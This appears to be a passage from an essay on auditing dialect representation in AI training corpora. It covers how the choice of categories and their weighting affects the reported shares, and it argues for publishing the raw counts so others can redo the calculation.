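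Finally, someone has to choose the categories, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the auditors had counted AAL as part of American English. The American share would then go from 92 percent to 94 and then 97, while Indian English fell from 8 percent to 3, and the figures wouldn't show that AAL had nearly disappeared. "Indian English" also combines many ways of speaking, and finer categories might reveal that one of them had vanished. But splitting categories leaves fewer pages in each, which makes the figures less reliable. And if every category gets equal weight in the corpus, dividing a group in two doubles its influence.

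Wu and Bodhwani separate describing what people think or how they write from deciding what a system should do about it. No formula can make that decision, but a developer can at least report it separately from the description. If the counts are public, anyone who disagrees with the auditors' categories or reference population can redo the calculation with different ones.
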